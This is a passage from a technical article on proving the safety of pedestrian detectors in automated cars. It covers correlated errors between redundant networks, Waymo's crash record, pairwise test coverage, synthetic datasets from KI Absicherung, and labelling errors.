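For p_system to stay below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, each network may fail with a probability of at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or once in about 71,000 kilometres. The team can test each network separately against this easier target. Since either test could pass a bad network by luck, the team splits the 5 percent between them, which leaves 2.5 percent for each, and −ln(0.025) is 3.69. Each network then needs 3.69 / (1.4 × 10⁻⁵), or about 261,000 kilometres. Together they need 52 million labelled images, which cost about 40 million euros, an amount a large carmaker could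 pay.

The calculation depends entirely on independence. A pedestrian in dark clothes who is half hidden by a van is difficult to see for both networks, so a miss by one makes a miss by the other more likely. The correlation coefficient ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together:

ρ = (p_system − p²) / (p · (1 − p))

Solving for p_system, and leaving out the factor 1 − p because it is almost 1, gives

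p_system ≈ ρp + p²

Dividing by p gives the probability that the lidar network misses a pedestrian the camera network has missed, which is about ρ + p. For rare failures p is negligible, so ρ is the share of the camera's misses that the lidar does not catch.

Even a correlation of 0.01 means that the lidar network misses one in every 100 pedestrians whom the camera network missed. The pair is then only a hundred times better than the camera network alone, whereas two independent networks would be about 71,000 times better. Each network now has to reach a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, and the number of images goes back up to 37 billion.

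| Arrangement | Test distance per network | Labelled images in total | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 15 billion km | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| Two, independent | 261,000 km | 52 million | €40 million |
| Two, ρ = 0.01 | 184 million km | 37 billion | €29 billion |
| Two, ρ = 0.58 | 11 billion km | 2.1 trillion | €1.7 trillion |
| Three, independent | 7,000 km | 2.1 million | €1.6 million |
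| Three, correlations of 0.01 | 20 million km | 6 billion | €5 billion |

All rows use the best-case assumptions of Gottschalk and colleagues and separate test data for each network. For three independent networks, they give 1.54 million images, but they don't split the 5 percent among the tests, as they do for two networks. Splitting it among three tests gives 2.1 million. For three correlated networks, they give 5 billion images, slightly fewer than the same method gives here.

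At a correlation of 0.58, testing the two networks separately takes more images than testing a single network directly, though the redundant design may still be safer.

### Networks that fail on the same images

The value of 0.58 comes from an experiment in which Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to classify images and counted how often both were wrong. They used EMNIST, which contains greyscale images of handwritten letters at 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR10, which contains similarly small colour photographs of animals and machines in ten categories. The networks in a pair had shared or separate training images, the same or different architectures, and the same or different methods for setting their initial weights. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

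The two networks' errors on EMNIST had a correlation of 0.71 when both learned from the same images and about 0.58 when they learned from separate images. On CIFAR10, the values were about 0.74 and 0.65. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference, so having two teams design different networks for the same data is unlikely to make the networks' errors independent.

On EMNIST, two networks trained on separate data each misread about 10 percent of the letters. If their errors had been independent, the second network would have misread about 10 percent of the letters that the first misread. The correlation of 0.58 between their errors implies that it misread about 62 percent of them.

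The networks could be failing together because some letters are hard to read. To check, Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were about them. For networks with separate training data, the correlation fell to around 0.25 in the most uncertain group but was close to 1 in the most confident group. Confident errors were rare, but when one network made one, the other nearly always did too. This is worrying for a car, because a confident miss is the kind of error a backup should catch. The evidence is thin, however, because the confident groups contained few errors, and an image with a wrong label would look like a shared error even if both networks had read it correctly.

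The researchers then tried to train the networks to make independent errors. They added a term to the loss function that penalises a network for giving the same wrong answer as its partner, and varied the term's weight. A moderate weight lowered the correlation to around 0.5 and raised the pair's accuracy by almost one percentage point from 93.5 percent. An extreme weight brought the correlation below 0.3, but mainly because the networks made more separate errors, and their average individual accuracy fell from 91 to 72 percent.

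Larger groups did not solve the problem either. Five networks trained in the ordinary way each misread about 9 percent of the letters. If their errors were independent, all five would misread about one letter in 170,000. In the experiment, all five misread about one in 25. Training for independence reduced this to roughly one in 33.

Giving each network a different view reduced the correlation more than different training data or a special loss function did. The 3D-MNIST data set contains handwritten digits as three-dimensional point clouds, and each of the five networks received them from a different angle, as a crude stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation was only about 0.25, without any special training. Each network was wrong on roughly a quarter of the digits, and all five were wrong on about 3 percent of them, compared with 0.1 percent if they had been independent.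 However, a correlation of 0.25 is still 25 times as high as 0.01, the value at which the test already needs 37 billion images.

The networks in these experiments sorted small images into categories rather than finding pedestrians in street scenes. They were wrong on between 8 and 34 percent of the images, whereas a car's perception might fail once in 71,000 kilometres, and nobody can infer the correlation of very rare errors from that of common ones. Real sensors also differ more than five views of the same digit do. Darkness impairs a camera but not a lidar, which emits its own light, so their errors should overlap less. But a parked van hides a child from both, and if the same company recorded the training data for both networks in the same cities, both datasets may lack people in costumes or on mobility scooters. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings do not apply directly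 to cameras, lidar and radar. The experiments do establish that a team may not assume that errors are independent and has to support that claim with evidence from its own sensors.

### Independence is as hard to prove as safety

To keep the savings in the second row of the table, ρ has to be about as small as p itself, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. When someone estimates a correlation from N pairs of observations, the estimate has a random error of about 1/√N. To show that ρ lies below √p_tol, where p_tol is the tolerable error rate for the whole system, the team needs

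z / √N ≤ √p_tol, so N ≥ z² / p_tol

The value of z depends on how certain the team wants to be. At the 5 percent level, Gottschalk and colleagues use the one-sided value, z² = 2.7, but their formula requires the two-sided value, 3.84. The required distance is 14 billion kilometres with the first value and 19 billion with the second, compared with 15 billion for the direct test.

A simpler argument gives the same result. Suppose the team wants to show that the lidar network catches at least 99 of every 100 pedestrians the camera network misses. By the rule of three, it needs 300 camera misses, all of which the lidar network caught. If the camera network fails at the required rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, collecting 300 misses takes 15 billion kilometres. A worse camera network would produce 300 misses sooner, but the lidar network would then have to catch a larger share of them to reach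 the same level of safety. Proving this would take proportionally more misses, so the total distance would stay the same.

Redundancy therefore reduces testing only if there is a reason from outside the test to believe that the sensors fail independently. This could be an argument from physics, such as that darkness affects the two sensors differently. Such an argument can be good, but it has to cover every cause of misses that the sensors could share. If it overlooks a single shared cause that accounts for one miss in a hundred, the test needs 37 billion images again.

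Redundancy also increases false alarms. If the car brakes whenever either of two networks reports a pedestrian, it brakes for the false alarms of both. Two networks that each cause one needless emergency stop in 10,000 kilometres together cause almost two, and five such networks cause nearly five. With three networks, the car could avoid this by braking only when at least two of them detect a pedestrian, because independent false alarms would hardly ever coincide. But it would then also fail to brake whenever two of the three networks missed the pedestrian. The probability of that is about 3p², so each network would have to be about 70 times more reliable than under the rule that one detection is enough. Even with perfect independence, the test would need about 150 million images instead of 2.1 million.

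Many cars do not have separate channels in this sense. A common design feeds data from all sensors into a single network, which can improve detection because the network can combine a faint shape in the camera image with a few lidar points. For testing, Gottschalk and colleagues count such a network as one channel, and only the direct test applies to it.

### Shortcuts and what they assume

Engineers have several ways to get by with less data, each of which replaces some of the missing kilometres with an assumption.

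One way to shorten the test is to count close calls, in which the car came within one second of hitting someone, instead of deaths. Suppose there are 10,000 close calls for every death. A rate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per kilometre then corresponds to one close call in 500,000 kilometres, and a test of 1.5 million kilometres would be long enough. However, the ratio would have to be right for this particular car, and it can't be taken from statistics on human drivers. A human driver who sees a pedestrian late usually still brakes a little, but a car whose network misses the pedestrian entirely does not brake at all, so a larger share of its close calls could end in death. Also, if the car uses its own perception to log close calls, the log will omit those with pedestrians the car never detected.

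Importance sampling concentrates the test on dangerous situations. The team stages or simulates them far more often than they occur in traffic, then gives each result a smaller weight to correct for this. Suppose a child runs out from between parked vans at dusk once in 100,000 kilometres, and this is the only situation in which perception could fail. The car is then allowed to fail in at most one of every 50,000 such situations, and the team can show that it meets this limit with 150,000 trials in which the car always detects the child in time. But the team has to know how often each situation occurs to set the weights. If children run out at dusk once in 10,000 kilometres instead, the actual death rate is ten times what the team calculated. The method also gives no information about situations that nobody thought to include, and a simulated child has to be as hard for the network to detect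 as a real one.

Prior knowledge can also shorten the test. A team has usually tested earlier versions and understands much of the system. Bayesian statistics can express this knowledge as equivalent to a number of kilometres already driven without a death. If that number were 14 billion, the team would need to drive only one billion more. But this would mean that the team was already 95 percent sure before the test that the death rate was below 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre, which is almost exactly what it set out to prove. An assessor who does not share that confidence has no reason to accept the shorter test.

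Another option, suggested by Gottschalk and colleagues, is to label the recordings with a stronger network that is too large or too slow for a car. The team would count how often the car's detector disagrees with this network, and use a moderate number of human labels to measure how closely the disagreements match real errors. This could remove most of the labelling cost, but correlated errors are a problem here too. When both networks miss the same pedestrian, they agree, so the miss is not counted. If their errors were as closely related as those of the EMNIST networks, most of the detector's misses would go uncounted.

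Kalra and Paddock list similar alternatives, including simulation, accelerated testing and scenario tests. They think pilot projects may be an essential step between testing and widespread use. They also recommend rules that change as evidence comes in, which means accepting that part of the proof will come only after the cars are on the road.

### The record of the driverless fleets

By June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas. Over that distance, its cars were involved in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for its human benchmark. Seven of its crashes injured pedestrians, and Waymo calculates that human drivers would have been involved in 93 such crashes over the same distance.

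The benchmark matters as much as the crash count. Waymo derives it from police reports on passenger cars in the same cities, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the number of injury crashes involving human drivers, because an estimated 32 percent of them are not reported to the police. This correction is uncertain, but without it the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74 percent, instead of 82.

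The reduction is 65 percent in Los Angeles and 90 percent in San Francisco, mostly because the human benchmark differs between cities. The benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's own rate ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles.

Researchers outside Waymo have reached similar conclusions by a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), uses the crash reports that US law requires from operators of automated cars. Many of these describe scrapes that no human driver would report. The researchers therefore read 736 accounts of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human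 drivers in the same areas, and ran into the vehicle in front 91 percent less often. The second figure is more informative about perception, because avoiding such a crash depends mainly on the car behind.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* breaks the result down by city. The crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the cars had not driven far. The San Francisco figure is much smaller than Waymo's 90 percent, but Waymo's figure covers only crashes with injuries, includes later years and adjusts for the riskier districts in which its cars drive. The gap shows how much the measured benefit depends on the method. The study is also not fully independent, because its mileage data come from Waymo.

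Insurance claims offer another check, because they reflect who was liable. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper, summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars led to 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent when the comparison included only human drivers in recent cars with modern driver assistance, so the age of the average human-driven car explains very little of the difference.

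Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The evidence on the most severe crashes is much weaker. Waymo's figure of 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths is based on 3 crashes where about 58 were expected. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85 and 99 percent. Gottschalk and colleagues assume the public will expect automated cars to be ten times safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars may well be that safe by this measure, but at the lower end of the range they would be less than seven times safer.

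Waymo's table does not list deaths separately. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) puts the American rate for 2024 at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, about 3.3 people would have died over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. By the rule of three, 250 million miles without a death would be enough to show that the cars are no worse than this average. Waymo has driven that far, although Kalra and Paddock considered such distances impossible for a test fleet. But the calculation only works if there were no deaths, and the national rate includes motorways and country roads that Waymo's benchmark leaves out.

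A more realistic test would allow for a few deaths. If Waymo's cars really cause 80 percent fewer deaths than the national average, they would have to drive about 525 million miles to have a good chance of showing that they cause fewer than average. Testing against the German target of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per kilometre from perception errors would take 34 times the distance Waymo's cars have driven so far.

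A developer also cannot work out from crash statistics how often one perception network misses people. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which examined 78 crashes serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag, found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. These crashes make the car's perception look worse than it is. Other events make it look better, such as when the lidar network detects a pedestrian whom the camera network missed, or when the pedestrian jumps out of the way.

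Another company cannot use the result either. The American crash reports do not include mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, wrote in December 2025 that only Waymo had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files reports, but without mileage it can only compare the mix of crash types. If a company's cars have a smaller share of their crashes at intersections than human drivers do, they could be good at intersections or they could crash more often everywhere else.

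Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, so their record is weak evidence for a car that a customer can take anywhere. Waymo also kept changing the software over the several years in which its cars drove these miles. A carmaker about to release its first system has no such record. Waymo calls its figures "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case to decide whether its cars are ready for the road.

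## Specifying the driving domain and the test data

A carmaker that has no crash record from a driverless fleet has to choose its own test images. To judge that choice, it needs a written description of what the detector will encounter. In *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications*, Herrmann, Witt and colleagues call such a description the basis of a robust safety strategy for functions built on neural networks.

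The specification starts with the operational design domain, which defines where and in what conditions the car may drive. For a city service, this might be all roads in Munich with a speed limit of up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry or wet weather but not in snow. This doesn't describe the people on those roads, so the team adds a list of attributes, such as a pedestrian's clothing, posture and size, how much of the pedestrian is hidden, and where the light comes from. Each attribute has a set of possible values. If the list also records how the concepts relate, for example that a bicycle can have a rider, engineers call it an ontology.

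The partners in KI Absicherung wrote an ontology for pedestrians at intersections. The supplier Valeo led this work and describes it in its final report, *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022). Experts reviewed the ontology, and Valeo filled gaps in the parts on light sources and sensor effects. Valeo also wrote a program that turns the ontology into an input form, in which engineers describe every computer-generated figure by the same attributes. A script can then look up any figure's properties by its identifier.

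### Who counts as a pedestrian

Even a familiar word like "pedestrian" can be ambiguous when labelling data. If the instructions don't specify whether it includes a person in a wheelchair or standing on an electric scooter, two labellers may decide differently, and the network then learns from contradictory examples.

*VALERIE22* (Grau and Hagn, 2023) presents a synthetic dataset of city streets that Intel made as part of KI Absicherung. For training and comparison, Grau and Hagn put pedestrians and riders into one class, "person". The full list has 34 classes, including caravans and guard rails, but none for wheelchairs, prams or scooters. A separate miss rate for wheelchair users therefore cannot be calculated from the class labels alone.

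A single class makes sense for braking, because the car must not hit any of these people. It is less useful for prediction, since a scooter at 20 km/h covers 5.6 metres in a second and someone on foot about 1.4. One workable definition would be "any human being outside a closed vehicle, whether standing, walking, sitting, lying or riding", with a separate attribute for how the person moves. The detector must then find both the wheelchair user and the scooter rider, and the team can still calculate a miss rate for each group.

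The test data also needs a rule for people who are partly hidden. VALERIE22 contains two boxes for every person, one around the visible part and one around the whole figure as it would appear unobstructed. One person in the documentation is 70 metres away and would cover 315 pixels, but only 6 are visible, so she is 98 percent hidden. Nobody could recognise a person from six pixels, so the team would learn nothing about the detector by counting her as a miss.

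Fraunhofer's suggested limits, a distance of 3 to 50 metres and less than half hidden, would exclude her. But they would also exclude a man standing behind a parked car with 60 percent of his body hidden, even though his head and shoulders are in plain view and any driver would notice him. The share of hidden pixels doesn't show which part of the body is hidden, so the team needs another attribute to record that.

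These rules affect training too. Valeo removed hidden pedestrians from the training data for its combined camera and lidar detector. That can be reasonable if the labels on hidden people are poor, but the detector is then not trained on them, and a test set filtered the same way would not reveal the weakness. The KI Absicherung partners held a workshop in December 2019 to agree on when a pedestrian counts as relevant.

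### 9,765,625 combinations and 1,125 pairs

With ten attributes of five values each, a pedestrian can appear in 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. With twenty attributes there would be 95 trillion. Software testers have long had this problem, and their usual answer is to cover every combination of a few attributes instead of all of them. For k attributes with v values each, the number of combinations of t attributes is

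C(k, t) · vᵗ

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t attributes out of k. For pairs, this gives 45 · 25 = 1,125. The proportion of these combinations that occur in a test set is its t-way coverage. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that researchers have used it to generate test cases for perception.

| Attributes combined | Combinations to cover | Images needed, at least |
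|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 |
| 2 | 1,125 | 25 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 125 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

So few images are enough because each image of a pedestrian contains 45 pairs. A standard statistical design covers all 1,125 pairs with 50 images, and each pair occurs in exactly two of them.

The argument for testing parameters in pairs comes from experience with ordinary programs. According to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), tests of two- to four-way combinations can find more than 90 percent of software failures. The paper also describes the method as a good fit for object detectors, but notes that a fault may depend on more parameters than the test combines. Testers therefore usually add random tests.

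If a detector finds the pedestrian in all 50 images, the team knows that no pair of values makes it fail every time, but knows little about pairs that make it fail sometimes. If the detector misses 10 percent of people in dark coats at dusk, for example, two images of that pair have only a 19 percent chance of revealing the problem. By the rule of three, showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 for every pair takes 3,000 images of each, or at least 75,000 in total. Showing the rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per encounter from the earlier example would take 37.5 billion.

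The 50 images also contain at most 6,000 of the 15,000 three-way combinations. A detector that fails only when the coat is dark, the light is low and the legs are hidden could pass a test with full pairwise coverage.

The way a team divides its attributes also affects how strict a coverage target is, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for systems that answer questions about images. Suppose a team merges clothing colour and clothing type, with five values each, into a single attribute with 25 values. Covering every pair of clothing and light then requires every combination of colour, type and light. Both versions can reach 100 percent pairwise coverage, but the merged one is a much stricter test. Distance raises a similar problem because testers have to divide continuous quantities into a finite set of values, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction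 Testing* (2022) points out. With five equal bands between 3 and 50 metres, one image at 45 metres represents every distance from about 41 to 50 metres.

Finally, a combinatorial test does not measure how often the detector will fail in traffic. If it misses 20 percent of pedestrians in the dark and 1 percent otherwise, and one encounter in ten happens in the dark, it misses 2.9 percent overall. In a test with five equally common light conditions, one of them darkness, it would miss 4.8 percent. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) tried two-, three- and four-way test sets on everyday photographs and concludes that they will never reproduce the developer's quality figures. One small experiment is weak support for such a general claim, but estimating a failure rate does require knowing how common each condition is, which coverage does not measure.

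### The attributes nobody listed

Pairwise coverage is complete only with respect to the list of attributes. If the list has no attribute for carried objects, a test set can cover every pair without including anyone carrying an umbrella or a mattress. In one of their worked examples, the KI Absicherung partners described how likely people are to wear sunglasses, which they could do only because someone had thought of sunglasses as an attribute.

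Valeo looked for missing attributes by comparing the outputs of its camera and lidar networks. Where they disagreed, it stored the scene with the speed limit, road type, weather, light and other details. Nagel suggests that if such scenes cluster at certain speeds, motion blur might be the cause, and the team should record more drives at higher speeds. Motion blur could then be added to the list of attributes. This work package did not include labelling the new recordings or retraining the network, so Valeo did not measure the benefit there. The search also can't find a pedestrian whom both networks miss.

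Statistics offers a rough estimate of how much a list leaves out, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a team examines n pedestrians and n₁ features turn up exactly once, the probability that the next pedestrian brings a feature nobody has seen is about

n₁ / n

Suppose a team examines 100,000 pedestrians and finds 50 features that appear only once each, such as a diving suit or a carried ladder. About one in 2,000 further pedestrians will then have a feature the team hasn't seen. Most new features are harmless, but if the detector misses only one in a hundred of these people, those misses alone amount to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter, 2,500 times the tolerable rate in the earlier example. To show that new features are rare enough to ignore, the team would have to examine about as many pedestrians as in a direct test.

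In *SynPeDS*, Stauner, Blank and colleagues (2022) offer KI Absicherung's main dataset as a way to study coverage. They do not claim that it is complete or free of bias.

### How KI Absicherung made its pedestrians

Real recordings contain few of the situations testers most want. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) lists a shortage of safety-critical encounters as a weakness of several large public datasets, including nuScenes and Waymo's. Valeo found too few pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used set of German street recordings, to set some aside for testing. With a computer, a team can generate images of a child in a dark coat at dusk as often as it likes, without endangering anyone.

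In KI Absicherung, one group collected data requests from the whole project, merged and ranked them, and passed them to the companies that produced the images. *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving* (Hüger, 2021) describes a continuous process in which the partners identified what data they needed, specified it and generated it. The data arrived in at least seven numbered deliveries, or tranches.

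The resulting dataset, SynPeDS, contains camera images, some with matching lidar measurements. The labels give the class of every pixel, the outline of every object, and two- and three-dimensional bounding boxes. Some images also have labels for body parts and posture. The producers used both a fast, game-style renderer and a slower one that simulates the physics of light. They designed some scenarios to cover conditions that the project considered dangerous or difficult for a detector.

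Intel's VALERIE22 shows how such images are made. A generator lays out a city street, with its width, pavements and building types. A second program places cars, trees and people at a density set for each kind of area. The software then varies the time of day or the camera position and renders the image. Finally, it adds the flaws of a real camera, such as noise, blur and coloured fringes.

One group of sequences combines 7 settings for the position of the pavement with 150 street widths, for 1,050 layouts, at times between 6:00 and 20:00. Another combines 5 pavement settings with 150 widths and two viewing directions, for up to 1,500 views. The sequences vary the street more than the weather. The descriptions of the eight groups include some night scenes but no rain, fog or snow.

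The variety of people mattered more than the number of images. Detailed human figures are expensive to make, so producers reuse each one many times, and a network can learn to recognise those particular figures instead of people in general. Grau and Hagn trained a network on successive stages of both datasets and tested it on real photographs. It recognised people better as the number of different figures grew, and VALERIE22 gave better results than SynPeDS with far fewer images. Overall performance fell when they added the fourth tranche of SynPeDS, and they link the drop to a bias in where the pedestrians stood. They could trace this bias because the files record every figure's position.

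Some synthetic datasets create many pedestrians from a small set of characters. *MOTSynth* (2021) varied the clothes, bags, hair and beards of 579 characters from the video game GTA V to get 9,519 "unique" pedestrians. This makes clothing more varied but adds no new bodies or ways of moving.

### How far a rendered street is from a real one

Researchers usually measure the gap by training a network on synthetic images and testing it on real ones. The score in Grau and Hagn's experiments is the intersection over union (IoU). If P is the set of pixels that the network labels as "person" and G the set that really shows people, then

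IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

A perfect score is 1, and a network that finds half the pixels and adds no wrong ones gets 0.5. The mean IoU averages this score over all classes. Here there are eleven, including road, sky and person.

Researchers trained the same type of network on four synthetic datasets and tested it on five collections of real images from Europe, North America, India and around the world. Of the four, VALERIE22 gave the best results on three collections and came a close second to SynPeDS on another. It did worse on the fifth, Mapillary Vistas, which consists largely of North American scenes, while VALERIE22's buildings and signs are European. On Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street scenes, a network trained on real Cityscapes images reached a mean IoU of 82.34 percent, which no network trained on synthetic images matched. For the class "person" alone, however, the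 network trained on all of VALERIE22 came within 1 percent of the real-data result.

That is impressive, but the test was favourable. Grau and Hagn had adjusted the simulated camera to resemble the one used for Cityscapes, which contains only daytime scenes in good to medium weather. The score is also calculated from pixels rather than individual people. Someone 10 metres away covers about 25 times as many pixels as someone 50 metres away, so a network can miss many distant pedestrians with little effect on its score.

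Training on a mixture of synthetic and real images can narrow the gap. In *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel (2025) trained a detector on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, and reports that it adapted successfully to real scenes. This saves the cost of labelling training data, but the team still needs labelled real images to check whether the detector has adapted.

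### Whether simulated failures predict real ones

These experiments show whether a network can learn from synthetic images. But a validation team already has a trained detector and wants to know whether, if the detector misses a person in a synthetic image, the car would miss a similar person on the road.

To find out, it needs pairs of images that show the same scene, one real and one synthetic. Here is an invented result for 1,000 pedestrians:

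| | Missed in the real image | Found in the real image |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in the synthetic image | 10 | 40 |
| Found in the synthetic image | 20 | 930 |

The overall miss rates look similar, at 5 percent in the synthetic images and 3 percent in the real ones, but only 10 of the 50 synthetic misses are also real misses. The synthetic images are still useful for finding weaknesses, since a pedestrian missed there is about seven times as likely as average to be missed in reality. They are nearly useless as proof of safety, because 20 of the 30 real misses do not occur in them, and a pedestrian the detector finds there still has a 2.1 percent chance of being missed in reality, compared with 3 percent for pedestrians in general.

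The obvious way to get matching real and simulated recordings is to use software to rebuild a real drive as a three-dimensional scene. Engineers run the detector on the original recording and on the rebuilt version from the same camera position, then compare the results person by person. They can then move the pedestrian, change her coat or have her step out a second later. For lidar, they can also keep the real recording of the street and insert only an artificial person. In both cases, engineers can check only the original scene against reality. They have no real recordings of the altered scenes, which are the reason for building the simulation.

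KI Data Tooling, a sister project of KI Absicherung, developed tools for this kind of work. dSPACE, which makes simulation software, extended its program for automatically reconstructing scenes from recordings and developed metrics for judging synthetic sensor data. The Munich research institute fortiss worked on efficient labelling, the integration of synthetic data and the detection of rare or unknown situations, according to its *Comprehensive data kit provides new impetus*. A paired test needs these parts, but a metric for how realistic an image looks can't replace the test. An image that looks perfect to a human may still contain a regular texture that the network reacts to, while a crude-looking image may make the network miss the same objects it would miss in a real one.

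Newer datasets make the comparison easier but don't settle it. *Cross-Dataset Generalization* (2025) presents a synthetic lidar dataset for studying the gap, with 100 scenarios, 40,000 frames and 500,000 labelled boxes. It covers about 1.1 hours of driving, which would be 33 kilometres at an average of 30 km/h. Gottschalk and colleagues count one new scene every ten metres, which would give about 3,300 independent scenes.

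The gap also includes behaviour. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* criticises the synthetic dataset SYNTHIA because its people do not behave like humans. It makes a similar criticism of ApolloScape, which it describes as three-dimensional scenes made from real videos. Behaviour matters little for a detector that processes single images, but it matters a great deal when the test includes prediction or braking. *PCICF* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that some pedestrian simulators put too little emphasis on appearance to be usable for verification.

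Synthetic images are therefore most convincing for finding failures, which the team then tries to reproduce with real people or dummies on a test track. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), on synthetic traffic signs, notes that synthetic images can supply rare or dangerous situations for testing as well as training. To use them as evidence that failures are rare, a team would need a table like the one above for its own detector and renderer, with enough real misses to support that conclusion. If the real miss rate is one in a million, collecting even 30 misses takes about 30 million real, labelled pedestrians.

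### A new season, country or sensor

A similar gap appears between two sets of real images when the season, country or sensor changes. KI Delta Learning, another of the four projects in what fortiss' *KI Wissen* calls the AI Family, looked for ways to extend an existing network to a new domain by learning only the difference, the "delta", instead of starting again. This can save a lot of training data, but not as much test data, because the network may get worse at something it could do before.

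Valeo studied such changes within KI Absicherung. It trained two types of network on synthetic video with seven conditions: dawn, sunset, night, fog, spring, summer and winter. It then trained "specialist" copies of each network further on one condition only and, to keep the comparison fair, a "generalist" copy further on all seven. The specialists generally did better in their own condition. For example, the generalist, unlike the specialists, mistook part of a shadow at dawn and a snow-covered pavement for road markings.

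This suggests using several specialised networks in one car, but each would need its own test, and the car would need a reliable way to choose between them, even when conditions overlap, as in fog at dawn. Valeo's later experiments also led it to doubt whether results from a single trained network are statistically meaningful. The same doubt applies to most comparisons in this field.

Moving a sensor can matter as much as a change of weather. Most public lidar datasets come from cars with the sensor on the roof, but carmakers prefer the bumper. Valeo compared the two positions in recordings by the American company Lyft. The roof sensor covered people's upper bodies much more densely than their legs, whereas the bumper sensors covered the whole body. If a network is trained with one position and used with the other, the pedestrians in its input therefore have a different shape. Valeo wanted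 to find out how much new data would close this gap, but abandoned the experiment because the project's lidar data arrived late and the measurements from different sensors were not synchronised.

### When the labels are wrong

Every miss rate depends on labels, and the people who draw them make mistakes. Suppose a proportion g of all labels mark a pedestrian where there is none, such as a statue or a poster. The detector correctly reports nothing, and the test counts a miss. If m is the true miss rate, and both are small, the measured rate is about

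m + g

With g = 0.001 and m = 2 × 10⁻⁹, a test with 1.5 billion encounters would show 1.5 million apparent misses, of which about three would be real. Having people check every one, at five minutes each, would take about 78 person-years, which is expensive but possible.

Missing labels are worse because they can hide a real miss. Suppose the labellers overlook one pedestrian in 1,000, mostly people who are small, dark or half hidden, and the detector misses half of them too. The detector then misses at least one pedestrian in 2,000, even if it finds every labelled pedestrian and gets a perfect test score. Checking the apparent false alarms recovers the people whom only the labellers overlooked, but not those whom the detector also missed.

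A second labeller, like a second network, helps less when the two tend to make the same errors. If two people each overlook one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will overlook one pedestrian in a million. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.01, both will overlook about one in 90,000. A test against these labels cannot by itself establish a miss rate far below that.

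The position of a label matters as well. If the label for a pedestrian 60 centimetres wide is 25 centimetres too far to the left, a detector that places its box exactly right has an IoU of only 0.41 with the label. Many tests require at least 0.5, so they would count this perfect detection as both a miss and a false alarm.

Synthetic data should avoid all of this, since the generator sets the position of every figure. Grau and Hagn expect such labels to be better and more reliable than manual ones. But in the first lidar data that Valeo received in KI Absicherung, in late 2020, the three-dimensional boxes had the wrong rotation and alignment, and training on them gave no acceptable results. Corrections in 2021 fixed only the static objects, so Valeo had to remove the moving ones before training. It later trained on the fourth and fifth tranches but left out the seventh, in which the lidar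 and camera data were out of sync.

Even a correct generator leaves developers with decisions to make, such as how to match lidar points to objects. Valeo's simulated lidar imitates the distortions of a real sensor. These distortions can shift a measured point from one object onto another. The software assigns each point to the nearest object, which may not be the one that reflected the beam. Valeo therefore added a second, undistorted set of points as a reference.

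A test dataset should come with an estimate of its own errors. AITHENA (2025) published a data card, a standard form that documents a dataset, for its synthetic images of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The card lists the version, the release date and recent additions such as radar data, with "None" under "Errors". An assessor would want to know how many labels were checked, and how. To show with 95 percent confidence that labellers overlook fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, a team would have to check the labels of about 30,000 pedestrians against a more reliable source and find none missing.

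## Finding the weaknesses of the network

Once a team trusts its test images and labels, it can look for the kinds of pedestrian its detector misses. KI Absicherung organised this search as a loop in which engineers name a way that neural networks fail, choose a metric for it, apply a remedy and measure again. Hüger illustrates the loop with brittleness, the tendency of a network's output to change sharply when the image changes only a little. The detector must still perform well under reasonable disturbances, which the team derives from the driving domain, the data and the sensor's specifications. The metric is the detector's performance on deliberately corrupted images, and an improvement after a remedy counts as evidence.

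### From nine concerns to fourteen

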